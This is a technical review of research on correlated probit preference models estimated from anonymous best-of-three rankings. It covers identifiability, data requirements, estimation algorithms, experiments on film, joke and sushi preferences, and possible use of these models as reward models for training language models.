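Psychologists had also applied these models to real choices. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fitted the unrestricted model to rankings of four career areas by 57 psychology students in Spain. The model did not fit significantly better than one with independent utilities and equal variances ($p = 0.41$), though 57 students are too few to rule out correlations. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) used linked comparisons from 96 women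 who chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to. The estimated correlation between preferences for Hillary Clinton and Nancy Reagan was −0.37 under one convention and −0.51 under another, although the model fit the data identically under both.

In these studies, each person ranked all the options or judged every pair, which would be impossible with 100 responses. Theorem 4.4 shows that no one has to judge more than three options, and the ranking formula shows that the pairwise and best-of-three choices can come from different people. Neither extension is a large mathematical step, since the tetrachoric correlation for two pairs that share an option already depends on only three options. But together they let a developer collect single anonymous choices instead of long questionnaires with linked answers.

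## Estimating the model and what it costs in data

In a finite dataset, the observed shares differ from the true probabilities, so the triangles from different triples don't fit together exactly. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues designed an algorithm that reconciles them, and proved how many three-way rankings are enough for it to work. They also proved a minimum number that any method needs. In their experiments they used maximum likelihood, which is simpler but has no such guarantee.

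### Reconciling the triangles

The algorithm starts by estimating each triple separately. It converts the observed pairwise shares into the distances $z_{ij}$, as in the identifiability proof, and then searches for the angles whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed frequencies. This gives the shape of the triangle but not its size.

The developer also has to decide which triples people should rank. There are 161,700 possible triples of 100 options, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues need at most $n(n-2)$, or 9,800. For each option $i$, they arrange the other $n-1$ options in a binary tree, where every option has links to at most two options below it. For each link, say between $j$ and $k$, people rank the triple of $i$, $j$ and $k$, which gives the ratio of $s_{ij}$ to $s_{ik}$. To compare two pairs that never appear in the same triple, the algorithm can multiply ratios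 along a chain, for example

$$\frac{s_{12}}{s_{34}} = \frac{s_{12}}{s_{23}} \cdot \frac{s_{23}}{s_{34}} .$$

Each ratio adds some error, so the chains should be short. Paths through a binary tree are short, so a chain of at most $4(\log_2 n + 1)$ ratios connects any two pairs. With 100 options, the longest chain has 24 ratios.

The trees don't seem to be necessary, though. A triangle gives the ratios among all three of its sides, and the tree construction uses only one of them for each link. The 4,851 triples that contain option 1 are enough to determine the model, and they connect any two pairs by a chain of at most three ratios. Using only these triples would require about half as many triples and make the chains much shorter, although option 1 would then appear in every question.

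Different chains between the same two pairs will give slightly different answers. The algorithm therefore looks for the covariance matrix that disagrees least with the estimated ratios. If $\hat q_{ijk}$ is the estimate of $s_{ij}^2 / s_{ik}^2$ from one triple, the algorithm finds the smallest $t$ for which some $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$(1-t)\, \hat q_{ijk} \;\le\; \frac{s_{ij}^2}{s_{ik}^2} \;\le\; (1+t)\, \hat q_{ijk}$$

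for every chosen triple, along with the usual conventions for $\Sigma$. For any fixed $t$ these conditions are linear in the entries of $\Sigma$, so a computer can check them quickly and then try a smaller or larger $t$.

Finally, the algorithm resizes each triangle to match the new $\Sigma$, which puts the estimated means from all the triples in the same unit. A second program then finds the $n$ means that sum to zero and minimize the largest disagreement with those estimates.

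As published, the program for $\Sigma$ doesn't require $\Sigma$ to be a valid covariance matrix, so with limited data the result could imply a negative variance for some combination of utilities. A developer could add the requirement, but the computation would be slower.

### What the guarantee costs

The amount of data depends on how rare the rarest ranking is. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that people rank any three options in any given order with probability at least $\gamma$. Their Theorem 5.2 then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every estimated mean and every estimated entry of $\Sigma$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth if the number of rankings $N$ satisfies

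$$N \ge C\, n^2\, \varepsilon^{-2}\, \gamma^{-24} \log(n/\delta)\, \log^6\!\big(n/(\gamma\varepsilon)\big) ,$$

where $C$ is a constant whose value they don't give.

Ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of options or halving the permitted error multiplies the number of rankings required by four, which is reasonable. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies it by about 17 million. Three options have six possible orders, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/6$ and the factor $\gamma^{-24}$ is at least about $5 \times 10^{18}$, or roughly 600 million rankings from every person on Earth, before counting the other factors. The theorem shows that the requirement grows slowly with $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but its bound is too large to use for planning a dataset.

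In practice $\gamma$ would be well below $1/6$. When the two red buses had a correlation of 0.9, only 10% of people ranked the blue bus between them, or 5% for each of the two possible orders. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the factor is about $10^{31}$. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-copies, which are the main reason to want a correlated model. A single bad response can also lower $\gamma$ for the whole set. If a response loses to another 99% of the time, the three orders that put it ahead have a combined probability of 1%, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/300$.

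The exponent of 24 probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem. To guarantee the shape of a single triangle, the proof requires frequencies accurate to within a multiple of $\gamma^{10}$. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so this takes a multiple of $\gamma^{-20}$ rankings, and combining the triangles multiplies that by another $\gamma^{-4}$. But for three similar options with equal means, where the formula $\theta_1 = \pi(1 - 2P_1)$ applies, 10,000 best-of-three choices are enough to estimate the angle with a standard error of only 1.7 degrees. Rare rankings do make estimation harder, since measuring a small share with the same relative accuracy takes more data, but the paper doesn't show that the amount of data has to grow as fast as $\gamma^{-24}$.

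### The least data that could be enough

Theorem 5.3 gives a lower bound for any method that fixes in advance how many people rank each triple. The proof compares two populations. In one, all utilities are independent with equal variances. The other is the same except that one pair of options has a correlation of $\varepsilon$ (before the conversion to the usual convention). A ranking that doesn't include both members of that pair has the same probability in both populations, so it can't help to distinguish them. The pair could be any of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so each pair has to appear in more than

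$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

rankings. If some pair appears less often, then for at least one of the two populations the method will, with probability at least $\delta$, get some entry of $\Sigma$ wrong by $\varepsilon/4$ or more.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each pair has to appear about 300 times. One hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and each ranking covers three pairs, so a developer needs at least 495,000 rankings. The theorem's accuracy is $\varepsilon/4$, so this requirement is for an accuracy of 0.0125, which is stricter than most developers would want. The theorem is stated for $\varepsilon$ below $1/16$, but its proof also works for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. An accuracy of 0.05 then requires at least 19 appearances of each pair, or about 31,000 rankings.

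Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call their algorithm near-optimal because its data requirement matches this lower bound in $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. But the lower bound doesn't involve $\gamma$, so the claim doesn't cover the dependence on $\gamma$ that makes the guarantee unusable.

The real requirement is probably well above the lower bound. The proof bounds the information in a ranking by the information in the person's exact utilities for the three options, and a ranking contains much less. As a rough calculation, if three options are independent with equal means and variances, a third of people rank option $k$ between $i$ and $j$. A correlation of 0.05 between $i$ and $j$ lowers this share to 32.4%. An analyst needs about 10,000 rankings for a 95% margin of error as small as that difference, even if they already know all the other means and covariances.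 If every pair has to appear 10,000 times, 100 options need 16.5 million rankings, about ten times the number of votes in the public chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues contrasted with reward-modelling data.

These figures are for an unrestricted $\Sigma$, where the covariance of one pair doesn't depend on the others. Structure can greatly reduce them. Suppose the correlations come from ten features, such as length or formality, and each person has a weight on every feature. The covariance matrix of the weights then has 55 distinct entries, however many responses there are. Any ranking of responses with different features helps to estimate those entries, so we can learn the correlation between two responses even if they never appear together. The hard case in the lower bound, with a single correlated pair among otherwise independent options, is then impossible unless those two options share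 a feature that the others lack.

If the features are unknown, a factor model can estimate them from the choices. It gives each option a loading on each of a few hidden factors. With five factors, 100 options have 500 loadings and 100 separate variances, compared with 5,050 distinct entries in an unrestricted $\Sigma$. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) suggests this structure for a related model when there are very many options, because the number of parameters grows only linearly with the number of options. If people disagree about something that none of the features or factors captures, the model will miss the correlation however much data it has. For language models, there is little alternative to relying on features or factors, because a typical response appears in only one comparison.

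### Fitting by maximum likelihood

For their experiments, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the model much as developers fit an ordinary reward model, but with a Gaussian probability in place of the softmax. The procedure has four parts:

- A linear network takes in a description of each option and produces the means and a triangular matrix $L$.
- The covariance matrix is $\Sigma = LL^\top$, which is called its Cholesky decomposition.
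- For each recorded triple, the computer projects the three utilities onto the plane of six slices and adds up the Gaussian density over a coarse grid to get the probability of the choice.
- Adam, a common form of gradient descent, adjusts the network to lower the sum of the negative log-probabilities.

The Cholesky decomposition solves the problem of valid covariance matrices. If gradient descent changed the entries of $\Sigma$ directly, it could easily produce a correlation above 1 or some other impossible combination. Any triangular $L$ gives a valid $\Sigma$. For example,

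$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{gives} \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The coarse grid is probably good enough for most triples. It is more doubtful for near-copies, where the Gaussian becomes very thin in one direction and can fall between grid points.

Maximum likelihood uses all the data at once and doesn't need a special choice of triples, but the optimizer isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. Ding, Imbens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models* that the log-likelihood of a probit with an unknown covariance matrix, unlike that of a linear logit, isn't concave and could have several local peaks. The identifiability theorem implies that only the true model fits unlimited three-way data best, but gradient descent could still stop at a different model. Fitting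 from several starting points is therefore a sensible check here too, although disagreement between the fits could now come from a failure of the optimizer as well as from a lack of data.

Personalizing predictions with the fitted model requires a separate computation. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use rejection sampling, which draws simulated people from the fitted Gaussian and discards those whose choices differ from the real person's. The prediction is the share of the remaining simulated people who prefer one new option to another.

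This works well for short histories. If the developer knows how someone ranks four similar options, about 1 in 24 draws matches that ranking, so 240,000 draws leave about 10,000 simulated people to count. With ten options, only about 1 draw in 3.6 million matches. To use long histories, a developer will need one of the methods statisticians created for large menus.

### Choices from larger menus

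Computation was the main obstacle for most of the probit's history. The probability of a choice from $n$ options is an integral over $n-1$ dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for a choice among three options but $10^{18}$ for a choice among ten. Three-way data avoid this problem because each recorded choice involves only a two-dimensional integral, however many options the model contains. Economists could rarely collect such data, since a commuter or shopper picks from whatever is on offer.

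Some early methods replaced the integral with a formula. Charles Clark's 1961 approximation treats the larger of two Gaussian variables as if it were also Gaussian, so an analyst can deal with the options one at a time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a 1991 comparison by Bunch and Kitamura in which no such approximation consistently beat the others and all had critical failures. More computing time improves the accuracy of simulation but not of these approximations.

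The simplest simulation draws many sets of utilities and counts how often they lead to the observed choice. If none of them does, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The count also changes in jumps as the parameters change, which makes it hard to find the best fit. The GHK simulator, named after the economists Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, avoids both problems. Suppose someone picked A from a menu of A, B, C and D. The simulator works as follows:

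1. It calculates the probability that A's lead over B is positive, and then draws a positive lead at random.
2. Given that lead, it calculates the probability that A's lead over C is positive, and again draws a positive value.
3. Given both leads, it calculates the probability that A's lead over D is positive.
4. It multiplies the three probabilities, and averages the product over many repetitions.

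Each step is a one-dimensional calculation, and the result is never zero and changes smoothly with the parameters.

Simulated likelihood still has a bias, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. If the true probability is 0.5 and the simulator returns 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, the average probability is correct, but the average logarithm is −0.714 rather than −0.693. More draws reduce the bias, and Ding and colleagues note that the number of draws per choice should grow with at least the square root of the number of choices. They also report that most applications of these methods have had fewer than ten options.

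Hajivassiliou and McFadden's method of simulated scores, published in 1998, removes the bias by simulating the gradient instead of the probability. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla \ln P(\text{choice}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla \ln f(X) \;\big|\; X \text{ leads to that choice} \,\big] ,$$

where $f$ is the Gaussian density of the utilities and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is easy to simulate. The computer draws utilities from the current model until a draw agrees with the observed choice, and then adjusts the parameters as if those were the person's real utilities. One such draw per choice is enough to make the gradient correct on average.

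Lee, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAUSS*, combine this identity with stochastic gradient descent, so each update needs only a small random batch of the data. Their method returned estimates in every run they report, including cases where the standard GHK software returned none. When both worked, the estimates were similar and the new method was faster. It should suit three-way data well, because a choice with probability 1/3 takes an average of only three draws to reproduce, while the favourite among 100 similar options would take about a hundred.

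In the 1990s, Bayesian statisticians took a different approach called data augmentation. The computer draws everyone's utilities given their choices and the current parameters, then draws new parameters as if those utilities had been observed. After many rounds, the drawn parameters show which values are plausible given the data. This is accurate but slow. In the tests in *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (2025), this kind of sampling recovered the parameters almost perfectly from a million choices among ten options, but took 4,504 minutes, or just over three days. It was not included in the comparison at 20 options. The paper's method replaces the sampling with an optimization over simpler distributions, and it still recovered the covariances well at 20 options.

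Some of the newest methods are still slow. In *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models* (2026), a gradient method took about 59 hours to fit a probit to people's purchases of pasta brands. But it also gave standard errors for the covariances, which an analyst needs to tell a real correlation from sampling error. Lee and colleagues also mention a 2026 proposal by Huch and Keane to approximate the choice probabilities with a neural network.

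Ding and colleagues handled the most options, and report good estimates in reasonable time for more than 100. Their method treats the utilities as missing data, as data augmentation does, but it calculates an approximate mean and covariance for each person's utilities given their choice instead of drawing the utilities at random. It then updates the parameters to fit. They fix the unit of utility by setting the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}$ rather than a single entry of $\Sigma$, so updating the covariance matrix only requires solving for one number.

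That result is mainly about computing time. The simulated datasets had 2,000 choices each, which Ding and colleagues say "seem to be inadequate" for more than 50 options. This isn't surprising, since 50 options have 1,224 free covariance parameters. The simulations were also an easy test of correlation. Every utility had a variance of 1 and every pair had a correlation of 0.5. This is equivalent to starting with independent utilities and having each person add the same random amount to all of theirs, which changes no choice. The results therefore don't show whether the method can recover correlations that differ between pairs.

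They applied the model to real data from 9,856 hotel searches on the booking site Expedia, each with 25 results. The options in this model are the 25 positions on the page, and the hotels' prices and ratings only shift the means. Every search is therefore a choice between the same 25 options and booking nothing, which is why fewer than 10,000 choices could be enough to estimate a covariance matrix with 325 distinct entries.

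## What the experiments show

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the correlated probit on simulated populations and on people's ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi. In the simulations, a probit fitted to best-of-three choices recovered correlations that a probit fitted to pairs did not. On the human data, the best-of-three probit predicted people's preferences better than the pairwise probit, but almost never better than an ordinary logit. The researchers have released their code.

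### The prediction test

The main test measures personalization. The researchers take six options that one person has rated or ranked, give the model the person's ranking of four, and use it to predict which of the other two the person prefers. Random guessing would be right half the time. On the human data, they train on 90% of the people and test on the rest.

The experiments compared five methods, which differ in their training data and in whether they account for several answers coming from the same person.

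| Method | Training data | Uses the link between one person's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Pairwise comparisons | No |
| Pairwise probit | Pairwise comparisons | No |
| Three-way probit | Best-of-three choices | No |
| Matrix completion | Each person's ratings | Yes |
| Direct estimate | Each person's ratings or ranking | Yes |

Matrix completion is a standard way to recommend films. It gives every person and every option a list of 128 numbers that together reproduce the known ratings, and uses these numbers to fill in the missing ratings. Among people in the training data whose ratings match the new person's ranking of four options, the researchers can then count how many prefer each of the other two. The direct estimate is the same count using only the known ratings. The researchers consider the direct estimate unrealistic when there are many people and options, or when the ratings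 are anonymous.

The logit can't use a person's ranking of four options to predict their choice between the other two, so it always predicts the one with the higher score. The gap between the three-way probit and the logit therefore roughly measures how much the correlations add.

### Simulated populations

The researchers first drew people's utilities from known probit models. The table gives the median accuracy of four of the methods.

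| Means | Utilities | Logit | Pairwise probit | Three-way probit | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Independent, equal variances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | Independent, random variances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero | Correlations of ±1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Zero | Random covariances | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random | Independent, equal variances | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
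| Random | Independent, random variances | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Random | Correlations of ±1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | Random covariances | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the means are all zero, every pair splits 50/50, so pairwise data give the pairwise probit no information about the correlations. In the case with correlations of ±1, the lower and upper quartiles of its accuracy were 0.45 and 0.54. This is what we'd expect if its correlations came from the starting point of the fit. For the three-way probit, both quartiles were 0.79.

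An accuracy of 0.79 may be close to the best possible. If the correlations are exactly 1 or −1, the options fall into two groups, and each person likes all the options in a group equally. Two options from the same group are then tied, so no method can do better than a coin toss on them. With eight options in two equal groups, for example, three sevenths of the pairs are ties, and the highest possible accuracy is

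$$\frac{3}{7} \cdot \frac{1}{2} + \frac{4}{7} = 0.79 .$$

With random means and the same correlations, the pairwise and three-way probits both scored 0.95. Two options in the same group now differ only in their means, so everyone agrees which is better, while people still disagree about options from different groups. This pattern appears in the pairwise shares, and a probit can reproduce it only with strong correlations. So pairwise data are sometimes enough for good predictions, even though they don't determine the model.

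When the utilities were independent with equal variances and random means, the logit scored 0.70 and the pairwise probit 0.66, because the pairwise probit fitted correlations that did not exist. The three-way probit avoided this drop in score. In the most general case, where both the means and the covariances were random, the logit scored 0.63, the pairwise probit 0.68 and the three-way probit 0.71.

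Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say the three-way probit matched the direct estimate in every simulation. Their results table has no column for the direct estimate, but the three-way probit is always within 0.01 of matrix completion, which also uses linked answers. So a developer with enough anonymous three-way choices could personalize about as well as one who had kept track of who gave each answer, at least when the population is Gaussian.

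The theorems leave open whether best-of-three choices alone determine the model when there are four or more options. If the researchers trained on favourites only, as the term "best-of-three" suggests, the simulations are some evidence that these choices do. But the simulations don't show how few choices would be enough, because the researchers trained each probit on about 9.2 million records (9,000 steps with batches of 1,024).

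### Films, jokes and sushi

The human data come from a Japanese survey of sushi preferences, joke ratings from a recommendation system called Eigentaste, and film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens. Every respondent ranked every kind of sushi on the list in version A of the survey, but not in version B. The researchers turned ratings into rankings by assuming that people prefer the option they rated higher, and put options with equal ratings in random order.

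They ran 16 comparisons in all, because they tried several versions of most datasets. For the films, they varied the minimum number of ratings a film needed to be included. They also varied whether they described each option by its identity alone or by features. The table shows six of these comparisons, all with options described by identity.

| Dataset | Logit | Pairwise probit | Three-way probit | Matrix completion | Direct estimate |
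|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sushi B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| MovieLens, films with over 1,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| MovieLens, over 50,000 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Netflix, over 150,000 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The three-way probit beat the pairwise probit in all 16 comparisons, by one to five percentage points. However, the logit also beat the pairwise probit in all 16. Against the logit, the three-way probit won once (by two points on sushi A), lost once (by one point on MovieLens) and tied to two decimal places in the other 14.

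According to the abstract, the experiments demonstrate "improved personalization". That is accurate if the baseline is a probit fitted to pairs, but developers currently use the logit, and the evidence for an improvement over the logit comes from a single dataset. The body of the paper more cautiously calls this improvement "modest" and attributes its size to strong mean effects. Some films and some kinds of sushi are much more popular than others, so guessing the more popular one is already hard to improve on.

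This explanation fits the other results. Matrix completion and the direct estimate both use linked answers, and neither beat the logit by more than two points in any of the 16 comparisons. On sushi A, the direct estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and still reached only 0.68, the same as the three-way probit. So the Gaussian assumption is probably not what limits the probit there. (The direct estimate drops to a coin toss on sushi B, presumably because too few people ranked the same six kinds.)

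A ranking of four options is also weak evidence about two others unless the correlations are strong. In the earlier example, one choice involving an option with a correlation of 0.57 raised the chance of a correct prediction only from 0.50 to 0.59, and most pairs of films are less correlated than that. Ties lower every method's score too. If a quarter of the test pairs had equal ratings and the researchers ordered them at random, no method could score above 0.875.

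Accuracy may also understate what the correlations add, because it only changes when the prediction switches from one option to the other. Suppose 70% of people prefer film A to film B. A correlated model might use people's other rankings to divide them into two equal groups, with a 60% chance of preferring A in one and an 80% chance in the other. It would still predict A for everyone and be right 70% of the time, like the logit. But its probabilities would be better, so its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.587 instead of 0.611. Comparing losses would therefore be a more sensitive test than comparing accuracies.

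### When each person gives only three answers

In an appendix, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with only three observations per person in the training data. This is closer to the situation of a developer with many annotators and few answers from each. The accuracy of matrix completion dropped sharply, for example from 0.67 to 0.53 on sushi A. They explain that three answers are too few to characterize a person.

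The three-way probit held up much better, since it never uses the link between answers. It beat the pairwise probit in all ten of these comparisons. It beat matrix completion in nine and tied with it in the other. It lost to the logit in six and tied with it in four, and the largest gaps were on sushi.

| Dataset, three answers per person | Logit | Pairwise probit | Three-way probit | Matrix completion |
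|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Sushi B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Jokes | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Netflix, over 150,000 ratings | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The correlated model was clearly ahead only on sushi A, and it fell two points behind there when each person supplied less data. It probably overfits the smaller training set because it has many more parameters. A penalty that pulls the correlations towards zero might prevent this.

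The cap also changes how much each person's preferences count. In the main experiment, the researchers picked people with probability proportional to how many options they had rated, so heavy raters dominated. With the cap, everyone has the same weight. If people who rate few films have more mainstream tastes, this may be why the logit's accuracy on the Netflix data in the table rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

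### The correlations in film ratings

Most of the strongest correlations in the Netflix data make sense. Besides the sequels already mentioned, the first two *Lord of the Rings* films have a correlation of 0.66, as do *American Beauty* and *Being John Malkovich*, two offbeat films from 1999. The correlation between *Finding Nemo* and *Shrek* is 0.65. The most negative correlations are between critically acclaimed films and mainstream hits, such as −0.45 between *Lost in Translation* and *Independence Day*, and −0.42 between *The Royal Tenenbaums* and *Maid in Manhattan*.

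The MovieLens correlations are much harder to believe. The highest include 0.61 between the family comedy *Father of the Bride Part II* and the James Bond film *GoldenEye*, and 0.59 between the comic western *City Slickers II* and *Little Women*. The correlation between *Much Ado About Nothing* and *The Truth About Cats & Dogs*, both romantic comedies, is among the lowest. Sampling error may explain some of these results. Five hundred films form 124,750 pairs, so the most extreme correlations will tend to be those with the largest errors. The paper's longer list of MovieLens correlations can't be used to check this, because it repeats the Netflix list, apparently by mistake.

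Another problem with film ratings is that people choose what to watch. Many of those who rated the second *Kill Bill* film had presumably liked the first. The identifiability theorem assumes that the same population chooses from every triple, but here each triple of films has its own set of raters. A correlation fitted to these data may therefore differ from the one we'd find if everyone watched every film. The sushi A survey doesn't have this problem because everyone ranked the whole list.

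### Choosing a sushi menu

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also used their fitted models to design small menus from the sushi A data. For each size from one to three items, they looked for the menu with the highest welfare, meaning the expected utility of a person's favourite item on it.

With one item, the best choice under every random utility model was *toro*, or fatty tuna. With two items, the models disagreed:

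- The logit's best menu was *toro* and *maguro* (tuna).
- The three-way probit's best menu was *uni* (sea urchin) and *maguro*.
- The pairwise probit's best menu was *anago* (eel) and *toro*.

The paper is inconsistent about the three-way probit's menu, where it translates *maguro* as "fatty tuna", though it translates the same word as "tuna" in the logit's menu. If "fatty tuna" is right, the three-way probit kept the most popular item and added sea urchin. If *maguro* is right, it dropped the most popular item.

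Either way, the three-way probit replaced one of two similar items with a different one. In the fitted model, sea urchin's utility has a high variance and is negatively correlated with the utility of both kinds of tuna, so it suits many people who don't care for tuna. In the test set, the three-way probit's menus of two and three items gave more people a kind of sushi they ranked highly. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a direct measure of welfare, because it ignores how much more a person likes one item than another.

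Differences in variance might be enough to explain this result, which the researchers present as an illustration of why correlations matter. Suppose three items have independent utilities. *Toro* has a mean of 1 and *maguro* a mean of 0.5, both with a variance of 1, while sea urchin has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3. The expected utility of a person's favourite from a pair is then 1.35 for the two kinds of tuna and 1.40 for *toro* and sea urchin. Sea urchin, the divisive item, is the better addition to *toro* even without correlations, because the people who like it tend to like it a lot. A logit misses this because it gives every option the same variance.

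The check against the test set has the same ambiguity. The share of people whose overall favourite is on a menu of two equals the share whose favourite is the first item plus the share whose favourite is the second. A divisive item can be many people's favourite without being correlated with any other item. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the correlations by including a probit with separate variances and no correlations in the comparison.

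### How close the tests come to language models

The options in all these experiments were films, jokes, kinds of sushi or simulated items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues didn't collect preferences between language-model responses or use a correlated probit to train a language model.

The closest the experiments came to this was describing films by text. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small language model, converted information about each film from The Movie Database into a list of numbers, which the linear network took as input. In all six comparisons of this kind, the three-way probit and the logit had the same median accuracy.

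The text descriptions also made some predictions worse. On MovieLens films with over 1,000 ratings, the three-way probit scored 0.57 with text and 0.61 when each film had its own parameters. With only the most popular Netflix films, it scored 0.61 both ways. A linear network may be too limited to infer a film's popularity from its description, and a full language model might do better.

Even these comparisons were easier than a reward model's task, which is to score responses that nobody has rated. The researchers split the data by person rather than by film, so the films in the test had generally appeared in the training data too, often with thousands of ratings. To be useful as a reward model, a correlated probit would have to predict from the text alone how a new response correlates with others, and none of the experiments tested that.

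## Using the model to train a language model

A sushi survey has a fixed list of options, but a language model can write an unlimited number of responses, most of which nobody has compared. A developer who wants to use a correlated probit in RLHF therefore can't store $\Sigma$ as a table and needs a function that computes the covariance of any two responses from their text. The developer also needs different data and must choose a single number for the policy to maximize. No published system appears to train a language model on correlated Gaussian rewards, so nobody has tested these steps together.

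### Computing covariances from text

A factor model can do this if a neural network computes the loadings. The utility of response $x$ (together with its prompt) to one person is then

$$X(x) = \mu(x) + \phi(x) \cdot u + \varepsilon(x) .$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average utility across people, and $\phi(x)$ is a list of $K$ numbers that describe the response. The vector $u$ says how far the person's weight on each of these features is from the average. It follows a standard Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ across people, and each person keeps the same $u$ from one prompt to the next. The noise $\varepsilon(x)$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent across responses. For two different responses,

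$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(X(x), X(x')\big) = \phi(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[u u^\top]\, \phi(x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') ,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[u u^\top]$ is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the two features are detail and formality. A detailed formal response has $\phi = (1, 0.5)$, a detailed casual one has $(1, -0.5)$ and a terse formal one has $(-1, 0.5)$. The two detailed responses have a covariance of 0.75, and the two formal ones have a covariance of −0.75 because they differ so much in detail. In practice the network would learn the features from choices, and they might be harder to name.

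Any function $\phi$ gives a valid covariance matrix, so the network can be an ordinary reward model with $K+1$ outputs instead of one. *LoRe* (2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) score responses similarly, with features shared by all users and a weight vector for each user. But they fit each user's weights with the Bradley-Terry formula and don't model the weights as Gaussian across people.

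If the noise is independent, the red-bus problem partly remains for paraphrases with the same $\phi$. A developer could make the noise correlated too, with the correlation approaching 1 as two texts become equivalent.

Correlations between responses to different prompts are harder to learn. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues treat every prompt-response pair as an option, so their theorem would require people to choose between, say, an answer about tax law and a recipe for bread. Annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time. If their choices are anonymous, the data can show that people disagree about detail in legal answers and in recipes, but not whether the same people like detail in both. Reversing the sign of $\phi$ for every recipe would reverse the sign of every correlation between a recipe and a legal answer without changing the probability of any ranking of responses to the same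 prompt.

A network may build in the assumption that a person's tastes carry over from one prompt to another. For example, if $\phi$ is a linear function of a text embedding, and the embedding represents detail in the same way everywhere, the fitted model will treat a taste for detail as general. That might be right, but testing it requires the same person's answers to different prompts. So although anonymous rankings are enough for the theorem, a developer who wants to apply what they learn about a user on one prompt to another should record who gave each answer.

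### Keeping rankings whole

Annotators have ranked more than two responses at a time since the early days of RLHF. For InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. It then split each ranking into all possible pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them.

This discards the information about correlations. In the example of the three buses, a correlation of 0.9 between the red buses cuts the share of people who rank the blue bus second from a third to 10%, but every pair still splits 50/50. After splitting, the log-likelihood of the data is

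$$\sum_{i \neq j} N_{ij} \ln P(i \text{ over } j) ,$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of rankings that put $i$ above $j$. Correlated and independent red buses give the same expected counts, so no model fitted in this way can tell them apart. Splitting also counts each ranking as three independent observations, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

To learn correlations, the developer has to keep the rankings whole and compute the probability of each one from the correlated Gaussian. The usual model for whole rankings, Plackett-Luce, applies the softmax to the full set to choose the winner, then applies it again to the remaining options. It has only one score per response, so it can't represent correlations. Old data may still be usable if the developer kept the original rankings, each of which contains 84 triples if it covers nine responses, or at least a label for which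 pairs came from the same ranking.

Ranking three responses means reading 50% more than comparing two, but it gives an order for three pairs instead of one. Annotators who judged those three pairs separately would have to read six responses. It is unclear whether people rank the lower places as carefully as they choose a favourite. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recommend best-of-three data but took theirs from existing ratings and rankings, and Xu and colleagues used a language model as their annotator. Neither group measured how much it costs to ask people or how reliable their answers are.

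Several recent datasets have more annotators compare each pair of responses instead of collecting more responses to each question. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, used four of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) and trained on the share of votes for each response instead of the majority's choice. More votes make each pairwise share more accurate, but they don't help estimate the correlations.

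Ordinary chatbot use could be another source of preference data. Xu and colleagues note that developers can gather feedback from it. An interface that offered three drafts and recorded which one the user kept would collect best-of-three choices at little cost. The drawback, again, is that users write their own prompts.

### Choosing the training target

Policy optimization requires a number for each response, but a correlated probit gives a distribution. The developer can reduce the distribution to a number in several ways, and these methods can favour different responses.

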